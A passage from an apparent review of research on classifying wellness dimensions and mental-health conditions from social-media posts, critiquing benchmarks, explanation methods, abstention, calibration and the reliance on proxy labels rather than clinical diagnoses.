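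Yang and colleagues also retrained MentaLLaMA without four of the datasets, then tested it on those four. The 13-billion-parameter version fell from 45.5 to 27.2 on CAMS, below zero-shot ChatGPT, and from 76.5 to 65.5 on IRF. Part of a tuned model's lead evidently comes from training on labels made by the same team that labeled the test data. The drop on T-SID was smaller, from 75.3 to 70.7, perhaps because the training data still included SWMH, which was built by the same researchers as T-SID.

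GPT-4's unfamiliarity with the annotators' conventions can't be the whole explanation, though. More examples should have taught it those conventions, but its accuracy was lower with 160 examples than with 20. The 2023 models may have handled very long prompts badly, or the extra examples may have been confusing.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have scored a 2025 or 2026 model on the labels in WellXplain, MultiWD or Holistix. Shakeel and colleagues leave large language models to future work. *Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (Haider et al., 2025) uses MultiWD posts, but to look for bias in how models answer questions about people with different identities. GPT-4's results from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how current models would perform.

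The closest tests use posts about stress, depression and suicide. *Mental-R1* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted and trained models on eight such datasets. The paper's own model, also called Mental-R1, is the open model Qwen3 trained further by reinforcement learning. The training samples several answers to each post and rewards those that match the annotators' label and follow five set stages of reasoning. The table gives weighted F1 for three of the datasets and the average over all eight.

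| Dataset | GPT-3.5, prompted | GPT-5, prompted | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Mental-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, yes or no (Dreaddit) | 68.5 | 72.9 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Suicidal thoughts (SDCNL) | 42.3 | 51.2 | 45.2 | 61.8 |
| Depression, three grades (LT-EDI) | 22.4 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 |
| Average of eight datasets | 45.3 | 53.3 | 48.8 | 65.3 |

GPT-5 beat both the fine-tuned Llama on average and ordinary fine-tuning, which averaged 51.6 in the comparison of training methods. Only the reinforcement-trained model was clearly ahead of GPT-5, so training on the labels doesn't guarantee better results than prompting. Wang and colleagues included no encoder such as BERT, so their study doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with the cheapest alternative. BERT scored 78.3 on Dreaddit in the MentaLLaMA study, but that study may have used different test posts.

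GPT-5's low scores probably don't reflect only a lack of ability. In SDCNL, 54% of posts are suicidal and 46% are not, according to *Cognitive-Mental-LLM* (2025), so GPT-5's F1 of 51 there is about what guessing would give. In LT-EDI, annotators labelled Reddit posts about passing low moods or questions about medication as "not depressed". A model that doesn't know those rules could easily grade such posts as moderate.

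Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models in *MiraMind*, a benchmark first released as MentraSuite, and reported much higher scores on two of the older datasets. Without fine-tuning on SWMH posts, DeepSeek-V3 classified 77% of them correctly and GPT-4o 75%. In the 2023 results, few-shot ChatGPT had a weighted F1 of 60 on SWMH, and MentalRoBERTa, the best encoder, had 72. On T-SID, the prompted models got between 70% and 81% right, compared with 40% for ChatGPT in 2023.

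On SWMH, prompted models may have caught up with fine-tuned encoders, but Xiao and colleagues tested only 500 of the 10,882 posts, and accuracy isn't the same measure as weighted F1. The improvement since 2023 may not come from better models. Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 74% on SWMH and 76% on T-SID, about as well as models many times its size, so differences in the prompts or the choice of posts probably explain much of it. On DepSign, which grades the severity of depression in Reddit posts, the prompted models scored only 36% to 45%.

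*MentalBench* (2026) avoids unstated conventions by taking its answers from DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. A psychiatrist helped turn the manual's criteria for 23 disorders into explicit rules, and three language models wrote 24,750 invented cases to fit them. Current models did well on orderly clinical summaries. They did much worse when the same kind of evidence came in fragmentary first-person language, and they had trouble telling whether a case supported one diagnosis or two. These results suggest that informal writing is difficult for the models even when the rules are public, though the cases were invented and not real forum posts.

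Researchers could easily test a current model on wellness dimensions by adding Garg's written guidelines to the prompt, letting the model reason before it answers, and scoring it on the same held-out posts as a fine-tuned BERT. Clinicians could then judge the posts where the model and the annotators disagree, without knowing which labels came from the model. Researchers would also need to guard against the possibility that a newer model has trained on the labelled WellXplain files, which are now public on GitHub. OpenAI's training data for the GPT-4 version that Mohammadi's team used ended in September 2021, before WellXplain existed.

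## Whether the models use the right words and know when they are unsure

A classifier can give the right label for a poor reason. If most training posts that mention "school" belong to the intellectual and vocational class, a model can score well by linking the word to the label, but then mislabel a post about bullying at school. It can also assign a probability of 0.95 to a wrong label. Neither problem shows up in accuracy scores. To look for both, Mohammadi and colleagues compared each model's attention with the explanation spans in WellXplain and trained models to withhold an answer when their confidence is low.

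### Comparing attention with the annotators' words

The attention-overlap score is the share of test posts in which the four tokens with the highest attention weights overlap the annotators' span by at least half. The attention rank is meant to show how concentrated the attention is, with a lower rank meaning more focus. The table gives both measures on WellXplain for models trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss and with Gambler's Loss, which allows a model to abstain.

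| Model | MCC, cross-entropy | Overlap, cross-entropy | Overlap, Gambler's Loss | Rank, cross-entropy | Rank, Gambler's Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 54 | 31 |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 91 | 137 |
| ERNIE | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 68 | 44 |
| XLNet | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 63 | 64 |
| PsychBERT | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 38 | 38 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 50 | 35 |
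| MentalBERT | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 30 | 30 |

No model scored above 0.28 on overlap. RoBERTa scored 0.00, although its labels agreed well with the annotators' (MCC 0.80). The two fine-tuned large models, LLaMA and MedAlpaca, also scored 0. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the models may be "right for the wrong reasons".

When trained with cross-entropy, the seven encoders as a group barely differ from random picking. They average 0.14. A program that picked four words at random from a 24-word post with a four-word span, roughly the averages in WellXplain, would hit at least two words of the span about 11% of the time, or 18% if the span had five words.

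RoBERTa's score of 0.00 is too low to be explained by poor attention alone. A model that picked four tokens at random would pass about 70 of the 618 test posts, and RoBERTa passed three at most. The cause may be a software detail. RoBERTa, XLNet and LLaMA add a symbol to a token to mark the start of a word, and BERT and its close relatives don't. A program that compared raw tokens with the annotators' words would almost never find a match for RoBERTa, XLNet or LLaMA. This would explain why all the scores at or near zero under cross-entropy belong to models that use such a symbol. It doesn't explain XLNet's 0.23 under Gambler's Loss, though, so it remains a guess that someone could check in the published code.

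Mohammadi and colleagues don't make clear whether half of the top four tokens must be in the span or the tokens must cover half of the span. In the post about failed classes, the span is "failed 3 classes the past 3 school years", which has eight words. If the top four tokens were "failed", "classes", "brink" and "another", half of them would be in the span, but they would cover only a quarter of it. Because of the four-token limit, each reading also makes some posts impossible to pass. One span in Garg's examples has 12 words, so four tokens can't cover half of it. Another is the single word "worthless", which can't supply two of the four tokens unless the model splits it.

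### What the rank measures

For a post with 30 tokens, one attention head produces a 30-by-30 table. Each row shows how one token spreads its attention across the post. The table's rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Mohammadi and colleagues calculated it by singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into separate patterns and gives the strength of each. The rank is the number of patterns with a strength above zero.

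A low rank means that many tokens share the same attention pattern, but it doesn't measure how focused that attention is. If every token attended only to "loneliness", or if every token spread its attention evenly over the whole post, all rows would be identical and the rank would be 1. If each token attended only to itself, every row would be as focused as possible, but the rank would be 30.

The numbers also have problems. Mohammadi and colleagues expected a good rank to be about 25, which they give as the average length of a span, but that figure is probably a count of characters. They also limited RoBERTa's input to 64 tokens, and a table with 64 rows can't have a rank of 91 or 137. They cite ERNIE's low ranks on MultiWD (19, and 9 with Gambler's Loss) as one reason to prefer it when users need explanations, but the problems above make that reason weak.

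### The dispute over attention as explanation

Both tests assume that the words with the most attention are the words that produced the label. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested that assumption on text classifiers built with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes words in sequence. It compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and how much the output changes when the word is left out. If attention explains predictions, the measures should rank the words in much the same order. The average rank correlation between attention and the first measure ranged from only 0.08 to 0.47 across the classification tasks.

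In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept a trained classifier fixed and changed only its attention weights. In a negative film review, the classifier had put high weight on "waste". They found weights that favoured other words, such as "was", and left the prediction practically unchanged at 0.01, where 0 is negative. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be the reason for the prediction, so highlighting the word with the most attention is misleading.

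Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the second experiment because a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so swapping in outside weights breaks the model they are supposed to explain. They also argued that attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. To test whether the weights carry information, they passed the weights to a much simpler network that handled each word separately. When identifying diabetes from hospital notes, this network had an F1 of 0.75 with the LSTM's weights, 0.50 with alternative weights trained to differ from them, and 0.40 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights evidently picked out useful words.

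Attention is harder to interpret in BERT, which neither side tested. An LSTM classifier of this kind has one attention layer, whereas BERT has 144 attention heads across 12 layers. After BERT's first layer, each token's vector already contains information from other words, so high attention to a full stop in a late layer may pass on information that came from "loneliness".

Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge the dispute but reply that the earlier studies had no expert explanations to compare attention with, whereas WellXplain has them. The comparison doesn't settle the question. The spans show which words people consider important, but when a model's attention falls elsewhere, they don't show whether the model relied on other words or relied on the right words without the attention weights reflecting it. Deleting the span and running the classifier again would be more informative, because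 a model that gives the same label with the same confidence can't have depended much on those words.

Attention may also be of limited use to readers. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested it with people on tasks where it agrees with other measures of importance. They still concluded that it fails as an explanation, judged by whether it increases people's trust in and reliance on a model.

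### Removing words with LIME

Garg and Shakeel and colleagues checked their models with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs no access to a model's attention. LIME makes many copies of a post with random words removed and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

probability of "social" ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if the copy still contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. If the probability drops by about 0.30 whenever "loneliness" is missing, that word's weight w is about 0.30. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. Because LIME changes the input and measures how the prediction changes, it comes closer than attention to showing what a prediction depends on. It can still underrate words with similar meanings, because if a post contains both "isolated" and "loneliness", removing one may change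 the probability little.

The two studies scored the words LIME picked against the spans annotators had marked. The first row below is a rough calculation of the score for a program that highlights the whole post.

| Dataset | Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WellXplain | Highlighting every word | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| WellXplain | BERT | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| WellXplain | RoBERTa | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
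| WellXplain | MentalBERT | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Holistix | Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Holistix | MentalBERT | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The words LIME highlights match the annotators' spans only somewhat better than highlighting every word would. They include most of the annotators' words, but also many others. RoBERTa had the highest recall, 0.85, on the same dataset where its attention overlap was 0.00. The two figures come from separately trained copies of RoBERTa, and Garg's sample had only 100 posts, but the contrast suggests that the zero reflects how Mohammadi's team measured attention more than which words RoBERTa used.

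Shakeel and colleagues take the Holistix result as evidence that MentalBERT is easier to interpret than logistic regression. The two models differ by 2.5 points in F1 for agreement with the spans but by 22 points in accuracy, so agreement with the spans is a poor guide to how often a classifier is right. MentalBERT's recall on Holistix, 0.7463, also matches Garg's figure for WellXplain to the fourth decimal. With different posts, a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

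Another approach is to train a model to quote its evidence. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned a text-generating model to detect depression symptoms in Reddit posts and copy out the words that showed them. Its quotations had a token F1 of 0.50 against the reference spans, compared with 0.19 for GPT-3.5 prompted with examples. Two psychologists and a speech therapist then judged 209 of the fine-tuned model's quotations, and at least two of the three found 154 of them (74%) relevant. A quotation can be useful without closely matching the reference, so low overlap scores probably understate how good the explanations are. But the experts disagreed, individually accepting 73%, 53% and 77% of the quotations. WellXplain and Holistix both include the spans needed to train a wellness classifier in this way.

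### Withholding an answer

A classifier that abstains on difficult posts can leave them to a person. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, proposed a way to train for this, based on betting on a horse race. A gambler can split a stake among the horses and keep some of it back. In the same way, the classifier splits a probability of 1 among the labels and an extra option, "abstain". The loss is:

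loss = −ln(o × p(correct label) + p(abstain))

The researchers choose the payoff o. Probability placed on the correct label is multiplied by o, probability placed on "abstain" keeps its value, and probability placed on the wrong labels is lost. For four labels, o has to be between 1 and 4, because below 1 the best strategy is always to abstain, and above 4 it is never to abstain.

Take a post that could be either social or spiritual and emotional, with o set to 2 and invented probabilities:

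| Output | Social | Spiritual and emotional | Other two labels | Abstain | Loss if the label is "social" | Loss if it is "spiritual and emotional" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.53 | 1.71 |
| Cautious | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The confident output does better if "social" is correct and much worse if it isn't. If those are the only two possibilities, it does better on average only when "social" is correct at least 74% of the time. Training should therefore lead the model to abstain on posts like those it often gets wrong.

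Under the decision rule in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the model answers if o times the highest label probability is greater than the probability of abstaining. It therefore answers in the confident example (1.60 against 0.10) but not in the cautious one (0.40 against 0.60). Researchers can also have the model answer a fixed share of posts and abstain on those with the highest abstention values, which is closer to what Mohammadi and colleagues did.

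The formula that Mohammadi and colleagues print has no payoff, and without one nothing would keep the abstention value from rising on every post. Their code probably does include one, because ERNIE's values for the first of the two MultiWD examples they discuss are only 0.04 to 0.07. But the values are so close together that a difference of less than 0.03 decided whether ERNIE answered.

### Why abstaining lowered the scores

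On WellXplain, abstention should have raised RoBERTa's F1, but the score fell from 0.84 when the model answered every post to 0.64 when it declined to answer a quarter of them. The last column shows the F1 if each unanswered post is counted as an error.

| Share of posts answered | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | 0.84 × share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
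| 95% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 85% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Bad choices about which posts to withhold can't easily explain a fall this large. If a classifier gets 84 posts in 100 right and withholds 25 at random, it will still be right on about 84% of the rest. In the worst case, it would have got all 25 right, leaving 59 correct out of 75, or 79%. An average F1 doesn't behave exactly like accuracy, but 0.64 is so far below 0.79 that the withheld posts probably affected the score in some other way.

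Counting the withheld posts as errors gives 0.84 × 0.75 = 0.63, very close to the reported 0.64. This scoring method is an inference, and the rows in between fit it less well. F1 is higher than predicted at 85% to 95%, then drops by 0.11 when the model withholds another 5% of the posts, a larger drop than 5% more errors would normally cause. Accuracy also stays at 0.93, though extra errors would normally lower it.

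The rows are easier to explain if the model withheld nearly all the posts of one class and the scoring program gave that class a zero. The F1 appears to be a plain average over the four classes, so it would fall from 0.84 to 0.63 if the classes had scored about equally, and a little less if the withheld class had scored below the others. The spiritual and emotional class is the hardest and makes up 20% of the posts, so the model could have withheld nearly all of it at about the point where recall drops from 0.87 to 0.70. The other three classes would then have an average F1 of about 0.85, so abstention would have neither helped nor harmed them much.

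The results differ on MultiWD, where RoBERTa's F1 fell only from 0.71 to 0.69 when it withheld answers on a quarter of the posts. Counting those posts as errors would have given 0.53. BERT's F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.60. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to the models withholding right and wrong answers at similar rates, which would make the abstention value nearly useless as a warning. They add that the result may not hold for other datasets.

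They attribute the drop in scores on WellXplain to the small number of posts left after abstention. Fewer posts would make the scores noisier, but wouldn't lower them for all seven models. A useful comparison would have been a simpler method that abstains on the posts whose highest label probability is lowest. It works with any ordinary classifier, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a strong baseline.

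### Calibration

Withholding the least certain posts only requires the probabilities to be in the right order. A moderator who sees "social, 0.90" needs more than that, because the number itself should be right. A classifier is well calibrated if about 90% of the labels it gives with a probability of 0.90 are correct. The usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts posts into bins by the probability of the predicted label and compares each bin's average probability with its accuracy:

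ECE = Σ (posts in the bin / all posts) × |accuracy in the bin − average probability in the bin|

Suppose a model labels 100 posts with an average probability of 0.95 and gets 85 right, then labels another 100 with an average probability of 0.65 and gets 60 right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, so the probabilities are off by 7.5 percentage points on average. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. A program that labelled every WellXplain post "social" with a probability of 0.37 would have an ECE close to zero, because about 37% of the posts have that label.

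None of the three groups that tested encoders on WellXplain and Holistix reports a calibration error, so the evidence has to come from related tasks. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of encoders that classify emotions in text. After recalibration, an adjustment that brings a model's probabilities closer to its observed accuracy, ECE was about 0.05 to 0.06 on familiar kinds of text and about 0.06 on unfamiliar kinds. ECEs from different studies are only roughly comparable because the number of bins affects the result. That study used 15 bins, while *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, a 2026 audit of mental-health classifiers across social-media platforms, used ten.

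Probabilities for rare labels need particular care. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), classifiers sorted segments of chat conversations into 11 categories, and their raw probabilities were much too high for the rare ones because training had given every category equal weight. The researchers corrected the probabilities with 4,549 carefully labelled segments, using isotonic regression, which replaces each raw probability with an observed frequency without changing how the segments rank. This improved the probabilities for 10 of the 11 categories, but the corrected estimate for one category was still 25.0%, against a true rate of 15.6%.

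The same problem could affect a wellness classifier trained on artificially balanced classes, as in Liyanage and colleagues' augmentation study. A model trained on equal numbers of each class will tend to overestimate how often the intellectual and vocational label applies on a real forum, where such posts are less common.

The existing test sets are also small for measuring calibration. If WellXplain's 618 test posts were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would have about 62 posts, and chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated classifier an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.04. For Holistix's 213 test posts, the ECE would be about 0.08. An ECE of 0.05 on either dataset would therefore be hard to distinguish from perfect calibration.

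## What a label on a post says about the person who wrote it

A perfect classifier would still give only the label that trained students would have chosen for a short text. Using that label for screening requires four further inferences, each of which can be wrong even when the label is right.

| Inference | What would test it | What the wellness studies offer |
|---|---|---|
| From a fragment to the whole post | Labels for both, compared | No test. WellXplain and MultiWD contain pieces of posts, Holistix mostly whole short ones |
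| From a post to the writer's life over time | Several dated posts by the same person | No test, and none possible without authors and dates |
| From a complaint to a clinical condition | A clinical interview, a medical record or a questionnaire | No test |
| From a forum's members to the public | A survey that includes people who don't post | No test, though two of the studies draw conclusions about society |

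Garg hopes that such systems will distinguish passing moods from lasting states and find people who don't yet realise that they need help. A model can't learn to make that distinction from WellXplain, because the dataset doesn't show which posts are by the same person. Garg also calls the wellness dimensions "clinical concepts" and describes mental illness as "cognitive decline", a term that doctors normally use for loss of memory or reasoning. Nobody assessed the writers of the posts for mental illness or cognitive decline.

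Garg suggests, as do Shakeel and colleagues, that the small number of posts about work and study points to good governance. This is the clearest overreach, and it comes from drawing conclusions about the public from a forum. The number of posts on a topic depends on how many people have the problem and how many of them write about it there. Suppose 1,000 people in a town are unhappy at work and 500 are lonely. If 1% of the first group and 6% of the second each write one post on a depression forum, the forum gets 10 posts about work and 30 about loneliness, although loneliness is half as common.

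Garg then infers that skills and work affect mental health less than relationships do, but that inference would require data on people's mental health, not a count of posts. Garg also suggests a different explanation for the low count, which is that recognising these posts may take special expertise. If so, the annotators may have missed some.

### From a fragment to a post

Researchers often classify a long post by cutting it into pieces, classifying each one and averaging the results. Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, did this with Reddit posts of at least 500 words, each labelled only by the forum it came from, such as those for depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder. Conventionally, researchers cut up the posts and duplicate pieces from the rarer classes before they split the data into training and test sets, which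 causes leakage. Hammad and Rababah got a macro-F1 of about 0.96 this way, but about 0.67 when they split the posts before cutting them up.

Some of that drop comes from the duplicates. WellXplain has none, so its scores are probably less inflated. Still, the drop shows that a good score on fragments guarantees little about how a model will do on new posts.

The part of a post given to the model also affects its performance. MentalBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it normally processes only the start of a long post. Hammad and Rababah instead gave it the passages with the most words typical of the various forums, which raised macro-F1 by 0.023. The gain is small but statistically significant (p = 0.008).

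A wellness classifier would also need a rule for combining sentence labels. Suppose the sentences of a post about a divorce get the labels social, social, social, vocational and physical, and the physical one is about no longer taking prescribed medication. A majority rule would correctly label the post "social", but a moderator who saw only that label would not know about the medication.

### Proxy labels and clinical diagnoses

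A proxy label, such as membership of a depression forum, stands in for a clinical assessment. Most studies in the field rely on proxies, which let researchers collect data on thousands of users without meeting any of them. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (He, He and Liu, 2026) reviewed 136 journal articles published from 2021 to the start of 2026. In 104 of them (76%), the labels came from communities, keywords, hashtags or users' descriptions of themselves. Another 19 combined automatic screening with human checks, seven used questionnaires, and six used clinical or administrative records.

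Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested three proxies for a schizophrenia diagnosis against clinicians' diagnoses. They trained one classifier on 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation's Twitter account, one on 412 people who had tweeted that they had the diagnosis, and one on 153 people whose tweets to that effect two psychiatrists judged genuine. Each group had a comparison group of Twitter users with similar activity. They trained a fourth classifier on patients diagnosed by clinicians and on healthy volunteers.

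The researchers then ran all four on posts by 29 other people, of whom 20 were patients and nine were healthy. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| What made someone a "case" in training | Accuracy on the same kind of data | Accuracy on the 29 people | Patients found (of 20) | Healthy people cleared (of 9) | AUC on the 29 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the support organisation | 0.89 | 0.21 | 2 | 4 | 0.20 |
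| Stating the diagnosis on Twitter | 0.72 | 0.48 | 12 | 2 | 0.38 |
| The same, judged genuine by psychiatrists | 0.80 | 0.55 | 15 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.76 | 14 | 8 | 0.82 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier trained on followers was the best of the four on the kind of data it was trained on and by far the worst on patients. Labeling all 29 people as patients would have given an accuracy of 0.69, higher than that of any of the three proxy classifiers.

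The errors suggest that the classifier trained on followers of a support organisation learned to recognise interest in mental health, because those followers include carers, clinicians and charities. It gave high weight to "mental", "health" and "illness", and flagged a healthy person who had used such words in passing. It missed a patient who swore a lot, because swearing was typical of the comparison group in its training data. The classifier trained on the vetted statements missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

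The experiment included only 29 people, so an AUC near 0.5 has a 95% margin of roughly 0.23 either way. The second and third proxies therefore can't be ranked with confidence, although the followers' AUC of 0.20 is clearly worse than chance. The change of platform is another weakness, because the proxy classifiers were trained on Twitter, but 99% of the posts by patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook.

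Ernala and colleagues compared word vectors to check that the language of the two sites was equivalent. The similarity was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. But in a later analysis, using a slightly different calculation, they treat a similarity of 0.907 as evidence that the followers' language is the furthest from the patients'. By that standard, 0.84 is weak evidence that the healthy volunteers' language was equivalent on the two sites.

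The fourth classifier may also have gained some of its accuracy by telling Facebook data from Twitter data. Of the 88 patients, 73 (83%) supplied Facebook data, compared with 32 of the 55 healthy volunteers (58%). Guessing "patient" for every Facebook archive and "healthy" for every Twitter archive would be right for 67% of the 143 people. The classifier's accuracy in cross-validation was 72%.

The study therefore can't separate the damage done by proxy labels from the damage done by changing platform. Still, *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, a review, found the same pattern, with the two studies that had access to clinical diagnoses reporting the most conservative results.

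The wellness datasets rely on the weakest of the three proxies for a diagnosis. Writing on r/depression is closer to following a support organisation than to having a vetted diagnosis, and a wellness label adds only the topic of the complaint. In Hammad and Rababah's data, the words that distinguish the depression forum from the forums for other disorders include "school", "parents", "family", "college", "job" and "money". A classifier trained to detect "depression" from such data would learn to flag people who write about college and money as likely cases, but many people have those worries without being depressed.

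### Medical records and questionnaires

Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) avoided proxies by recruiting patients at the emergency department of a large city hospital who agreed to share both their Facebook history and their medical records. According to Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses*, the researchers matched each of 114 patients whose records showed a depression diagnosis to five whose records did not. They excluded one person who had written too little, which left a sample of 683, and analysed 524,292 Facebook updates from the years before the diagnosis.

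Using only language from before the first recorded diagnosis, the model had an AUC of 0.69, about the same as screening questionnaires judged against medical records. With this many patients, the margin of error is about 0.06 either way. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* gives a slightly higher AUC of 0.72 for the sample and puts the threshold for "sufficient" discrimination at 0.70.

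The result is modest but much more meaningful than a high score on proxy labels, because the diagnosis came from a clinic and the posts were written before it. It also took a lot of text, an average of about 770 updates per person, whereas a WellXplain classifier gets one sentence.

Medical records are an imperfect check on the model's predictions, though. Medical Xpress notes that a recorded diagnosis doesn't always meet the standard of a structured clinical interview, and that the sample was strictly urban. Some comparison patients may have had depression that no doctor had recorded, and if the model picked them out, that would count as a mistake.

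A related study, *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, used about 20 million words written by 999 consenting patients. Facebook language predicted 18 of 21 groups of conditions better than demographic information did. It worked particularly well for diabetes and for anxiety, depression and psychosis, so the posts evidently reflect how people live as well as how they feel. This supports paying attention to areas of life, as the wellness datasets do, but it also suggests that the same language can accompany very different conditions.

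Questionnaires allow a finer comparison because they give each person a score instead of a yes or no. *Head versus heart* compared Facebook language with people's loneliness and depression scores. The last column is the square of BERT's correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores between people that its predictions account for.

| Score | Correlation, age and gender only | Correlation, BERT on Facebook posts | Correlation, both together | Share of variation, BERT alone |
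|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4% |
| Depression | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 10% |

The loneliness figure is the closest available check on the "social" dimension, since loneliness is one of the main signs annotators look for. Posts on an ordinary Facebook page are a poor guide to loneliness. Earlier research cited in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* found correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 between Facebook language and overall wellbeing.

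An explicit complaint can be reliable despite these weak correlations. Someone who writes "I have no real friends" on a support forum is probably lonely that day, and a moderator would be right to believe it. It is harder to identify lonely people who post about something else, and to tell how long the feeling lasts.

### The months before a diagnosis

*Enabling Early Health Care Intervention by Detecting Depression* (Owen, Antypas and colleagues, 2023) examines whether depression shows in people's posts before anyone diagnoses it. The study used 70 Reddit users who later wrote that they had been diagnosed and indicated roughly when, and matched each with ten others who had written a similar number of posts. The data excluded mental-health forums, so the classifiers had to work from what people wrote elsewhere on Reddit.

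The team trained and tested each model four times, with more comparison users each time. The table gives MentalBERT's results, averaged over three runs.

| Comparison users per depressed user | Depressed users found (of 70) | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

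(Owen and colleagues print 0.167 for flagging everyone in the second row, but a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1 give 0.40.)

With equal numbers of depressed and comparison users, MentalBERT found 59 of the 70 depressed users but also flagged about 31 of the 70 comparison users. With ten comparison users for each depressed one, it flagged almost nobody. This was probably a failure of training, because when only one user in 11 is depressed, a model can keep its loss low by nearly always answering "not depressed". The posts probably still contained useful information, since a much simpler classifier based on word vectors found 26 of the 70 depressed users in the same test, though only about one in five of the people it flagged was depressed.

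The depressed users also wrote longer posts, averaging 47 words compared with 22. The researchers matched users on the number of posts but not their length, so a classifier could have told the groups apart partly by how much people wrote or the kind of discussion they joined. Longer posts might be a real sign of depression, but they might equally reflect a preference for advice forums over gaming ones. In the larger collection that the sample came from, "relationship" and "woman" were among the words most typical of depressed users, while "game", "trade" and "team" were typical of other users.

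In a second experiment, Owen and colleagues varied how many weeks of posts the models read. BERT did best with posts from the last 12 weeks before diagnosis, and MentalBERT with the last 16 or 24. They conclude that the three to four months before diagnosis are the most revealing. Posts were more negative between four and eight weeks before diagnosis than in any other four-week period.

These timings are uncertain because the diagnosis dates are estimates. The source data give broad ranges for when users were diagnosed, such as "between 2 months and 1 year ago" or "between 1 and 3 years ago". If an estimated date can be off by several months, a difference between 12 and 16 weeks of posts doesn't mean much. Only 56 of the depressed users had posted recently enough to be included in this experiment.

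Plank and Zlomuzica (2025), in *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media*, used a similar approach on a larger scale, inferring when users were diagnosed from what they wrote about themselves. Around the time of a bipolar diagnosis, users' language changed in many ways, including signs of mood disturbance, substance abuse and hospital stays. This is better evidence that posts follow the course of an illness than a single post could be, although a self-reported diagnosis is still a proxy.

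### Scoring wellbeing over a timeline

Most of the studies above only sort people into groups, such as depressed and not depressed. The workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology (CLPsych) has organised contests on tracking how well somebody is doing from one post to the next, which is closer to what a clinician would want. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams scored each post for wellbeing from 1 to 10, based on the writer's social, occupational and psychological functioning. Teams also identified passages showing "adaptive" and "maladaptive" states, meaning roughly those that help a person cope and those that make coping harder.

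Under single-label wellness rules, the invented post "Work is awful, but my sister rang and I actually slept" would probably be labelled "vocational". In the CLPsych scheme, the words about the sister and the sleep would count as adaptive evidence, and the score would reflect both halves of the post.

The order of the scores carries information too. Suppose that two people each have six posts:

- Person A: 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8
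- Person B: 2, 8, 2, 8, 2, 8

A's and B's scores both average 5 and have the same spread. But A has recovered, or at least improved, while B swings from one extreme to the other. One way to measure the difference is to average the squared change from each post to the next, which gives 7.2 for A and 36 for B.

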